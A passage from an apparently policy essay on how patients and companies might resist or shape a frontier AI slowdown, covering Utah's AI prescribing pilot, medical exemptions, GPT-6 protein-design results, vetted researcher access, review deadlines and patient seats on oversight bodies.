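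ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state expanded the experiment in October, adding three pilots for refills, first prescriptions of acne treatments, and care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

If Utah canceled the Doctronic pilot, its users would be identifiable, they would be losing a specific service, and one state office could reverse the decision. But few of them would be facing death. The pilot covers drugs such as statins, blood pressure pills and birth control, and Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* describes the alternative as waiting days or weeks for an appointment. Some people would miss doses, and a few might have strokes over several years because of it, but nobody could easily trace those strokes to the cancellation. The users would be more like the people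 who tried to keep GPT-4o than like ACT UP.

The pilot's institutional supporters would have more reason to fight. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the state's AI program by October, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026). Supporters would also have data from the state. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the state is tracking safety, cost, and whether patients get refills on time and keep taking their medicine, and has promised to publish the findings.

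A frontier slowdown would be unlikely to end the pilot unless the software depended on a model that the slowdown removed. A safety problem or a dispute over the rules seems more likely to do so. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, had already called the state's approach a "flawed regulatory playbook".

### Could companies stand in for patients?

If patients don't organize, companies that oppose a slowdown could pay for a campaign in their name. On Wilson's account these companies have the strongest motive to act, and they have plenty of money. Carpenter and his colleagues suggested that large drug companies might do something similar by allying with patient groups or creating "front" groups to pressure the FDA, although they had too little data to test this.

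Sponsors could pay for advertisements, lobbyists and flights to Washington for patients with moving stories. The patients might be sincere, but sponsors also affect what a group asks for. If a slowdown threatened a cancer project, the patients might need only an exemption for that project. A chipmaker that wanted to sell more chips would gain almost nothing from the exemption, so it would prefer the patients to oppose the whole slowdown.

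In 2026 opponents of a slowdown hardly needed patients' support, since the president already agreed with them. If Congress became serious about a slowdown, people with cancer would become valuable allies. A company-funded campaign could then apply much of the political pressure that a patient movement would, though reporters would soon ask who had paid for it.

### Medical exemptions and the protein-design results

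Supporters of a slowdown could answer patients before any such campaign began, most simply by writing a medical exemption themselves, as Newton asks them to do. The FDA's faster procedures of 1988 and 1992 were similar exceptions for serious diseases. The agency could limit them this way because every drug application names a disease. A general-purpose AI model isn't tied to a specific use, and the same system may help with both tumors and computer viruses.

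An exemption limited to specialized medical AI would be easy to define. It would cover software that reads mammograms and protein-design programs such as RFdiffusion. But it would leave out some useful general-purpose models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, describes general-purpose models that design new proteins by reasoning and writing code.

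*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the laboratory results. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Many drugs work by attaching to a target. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19 percent, but in a separate experiment.

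The second experiment went better, partly because it started from proteins that already worked. The models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new versions attached to their targets. They also altered parts of five antibodies already used as treatments, and 179 of the 272 new versions still attached.

The most important result for a slowdown comes from MotifBench, a computer test of how well models design proteins around a given structural feature. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, but 43.7 percent of the designs from a newer, unreleased OpenAI model met the test's requirements, compared with 27.8 percent of RFdiffusion's. Nobody has yet confirmed that result in a laboratory. If it holds up, a slowdown that exempted specialized AI would protect RFdiffusion but might hold back the stronger model.

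The loss to patients is easy to exaggerate. Turning a protein that attaches to its target into a medicine still takes many years and involves many failures. The first experiment also relied on specialized models, and researchers could keep using GPT-6.2 while a slowdown delayed its successors.

Pandolfi's broader objection to exemptions, in *The Hidden Healthcare Cost of AI Overreach*, is that medical AI builds on general progress. He points out that AlphaGo, a program that played a board game, influenced AlphaFold. This is plausible, but it would count against slowing almost any kind of computing, and he doesn't estimate how long the delay would be.

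Lawmakers could instead exempt any model that scientists use for medicine. That would protect GPT-6's successors, but it would probably end the slowdown. A company has to train a frontier model before anyone can use it on cancer, and the same model can then be used for everything else. Every company would seek medical uses for its models to qualify for the exemption. The exemption would also favor some of the most dangerous abilities. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an earlier OpenAI model was very good at protein-design tasks, in tests meant to show how much it could help someone misuse biology.

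### Access for vetted researchers

A slowdown could delay a model's general release but let approved medical researchers use it, much as expanded access lets patients use unapproved drugs. OpenAI already does something similar. According to its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, the company can reserve the most sensitive biological capabilities for trusted users.

This would suit the protein-design case well, because a cancer laboratory could use the unreleased model under supervision. It would not help if the slowdown stopped companies from training the model at all. It would also depend on companies' cooperation. The treatment IND program of 1987 reached few patients because companies had little reason to take part, and an AI company might likewise turn away a small university laboratory that was expensive to check and supervise. Lawmakers could require companies to provide access and have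 an outside body choose the researchers. They should also have someone measure the effects of early access, which the government failed to do with ddI.

### Criteria and end dates

Patients would find a delay easier to accept if they knew how long it would last and what would end it. Accelerated approval gave companies a written standard, and the user-fee law of 1992 gave the FDA deadlines. Both have weaknesses that an AI slowdown would share. A written standard can still be vague, as the dispute over AMT-130 showed. The state lawmakers' test for ending a slowdown was even vaguer, since it required only that safety had clearly overtaken capabilities.

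Carpenter told Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups all start to weigh in as an FDA deadline approaches. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems later, although FDA staff had disputed an earlier version of the analysis. Far more money would be at stake in a deadline for AI.

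The FDA's deadlines are worth copying in one respect, because they require a decision but leave the agency free to say no. A slowdown could likewise require officials to publish the test results every six months, say, state which criteria the companies had not met, and either end the slowdown or renew it. Patients would have no guaranteed end date, but they would get a regular chance to challenge the reasons for the delay.

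### Seats for patients

ACT UP won seats on the committees that ran AIDS research, and patients could ask for seats on whatever body oversaw an AI slowdown. They could tell that body which research had stalled, and they might notice a harmful rule before engineers did.

A seat doesn't guarantee independence or good judgment. POGO's *Drug Money* reports that many of the patient and consumer representatives whom the FDA consulted about its review process came from groups with ties to drug companies. Congress had also required the FDA to negotiate with companies but only to consult patients, which gave the industry the stronger position. Mark Harrington's vote for ddC showed that even a well-informed activist can conform to the group.

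The advice would also depend on which patients were chosen, because some would accept much more risk from AI than others. Healthy people would have an equally good claim to a seat, since a mistake about frontier AI could harm everyone.
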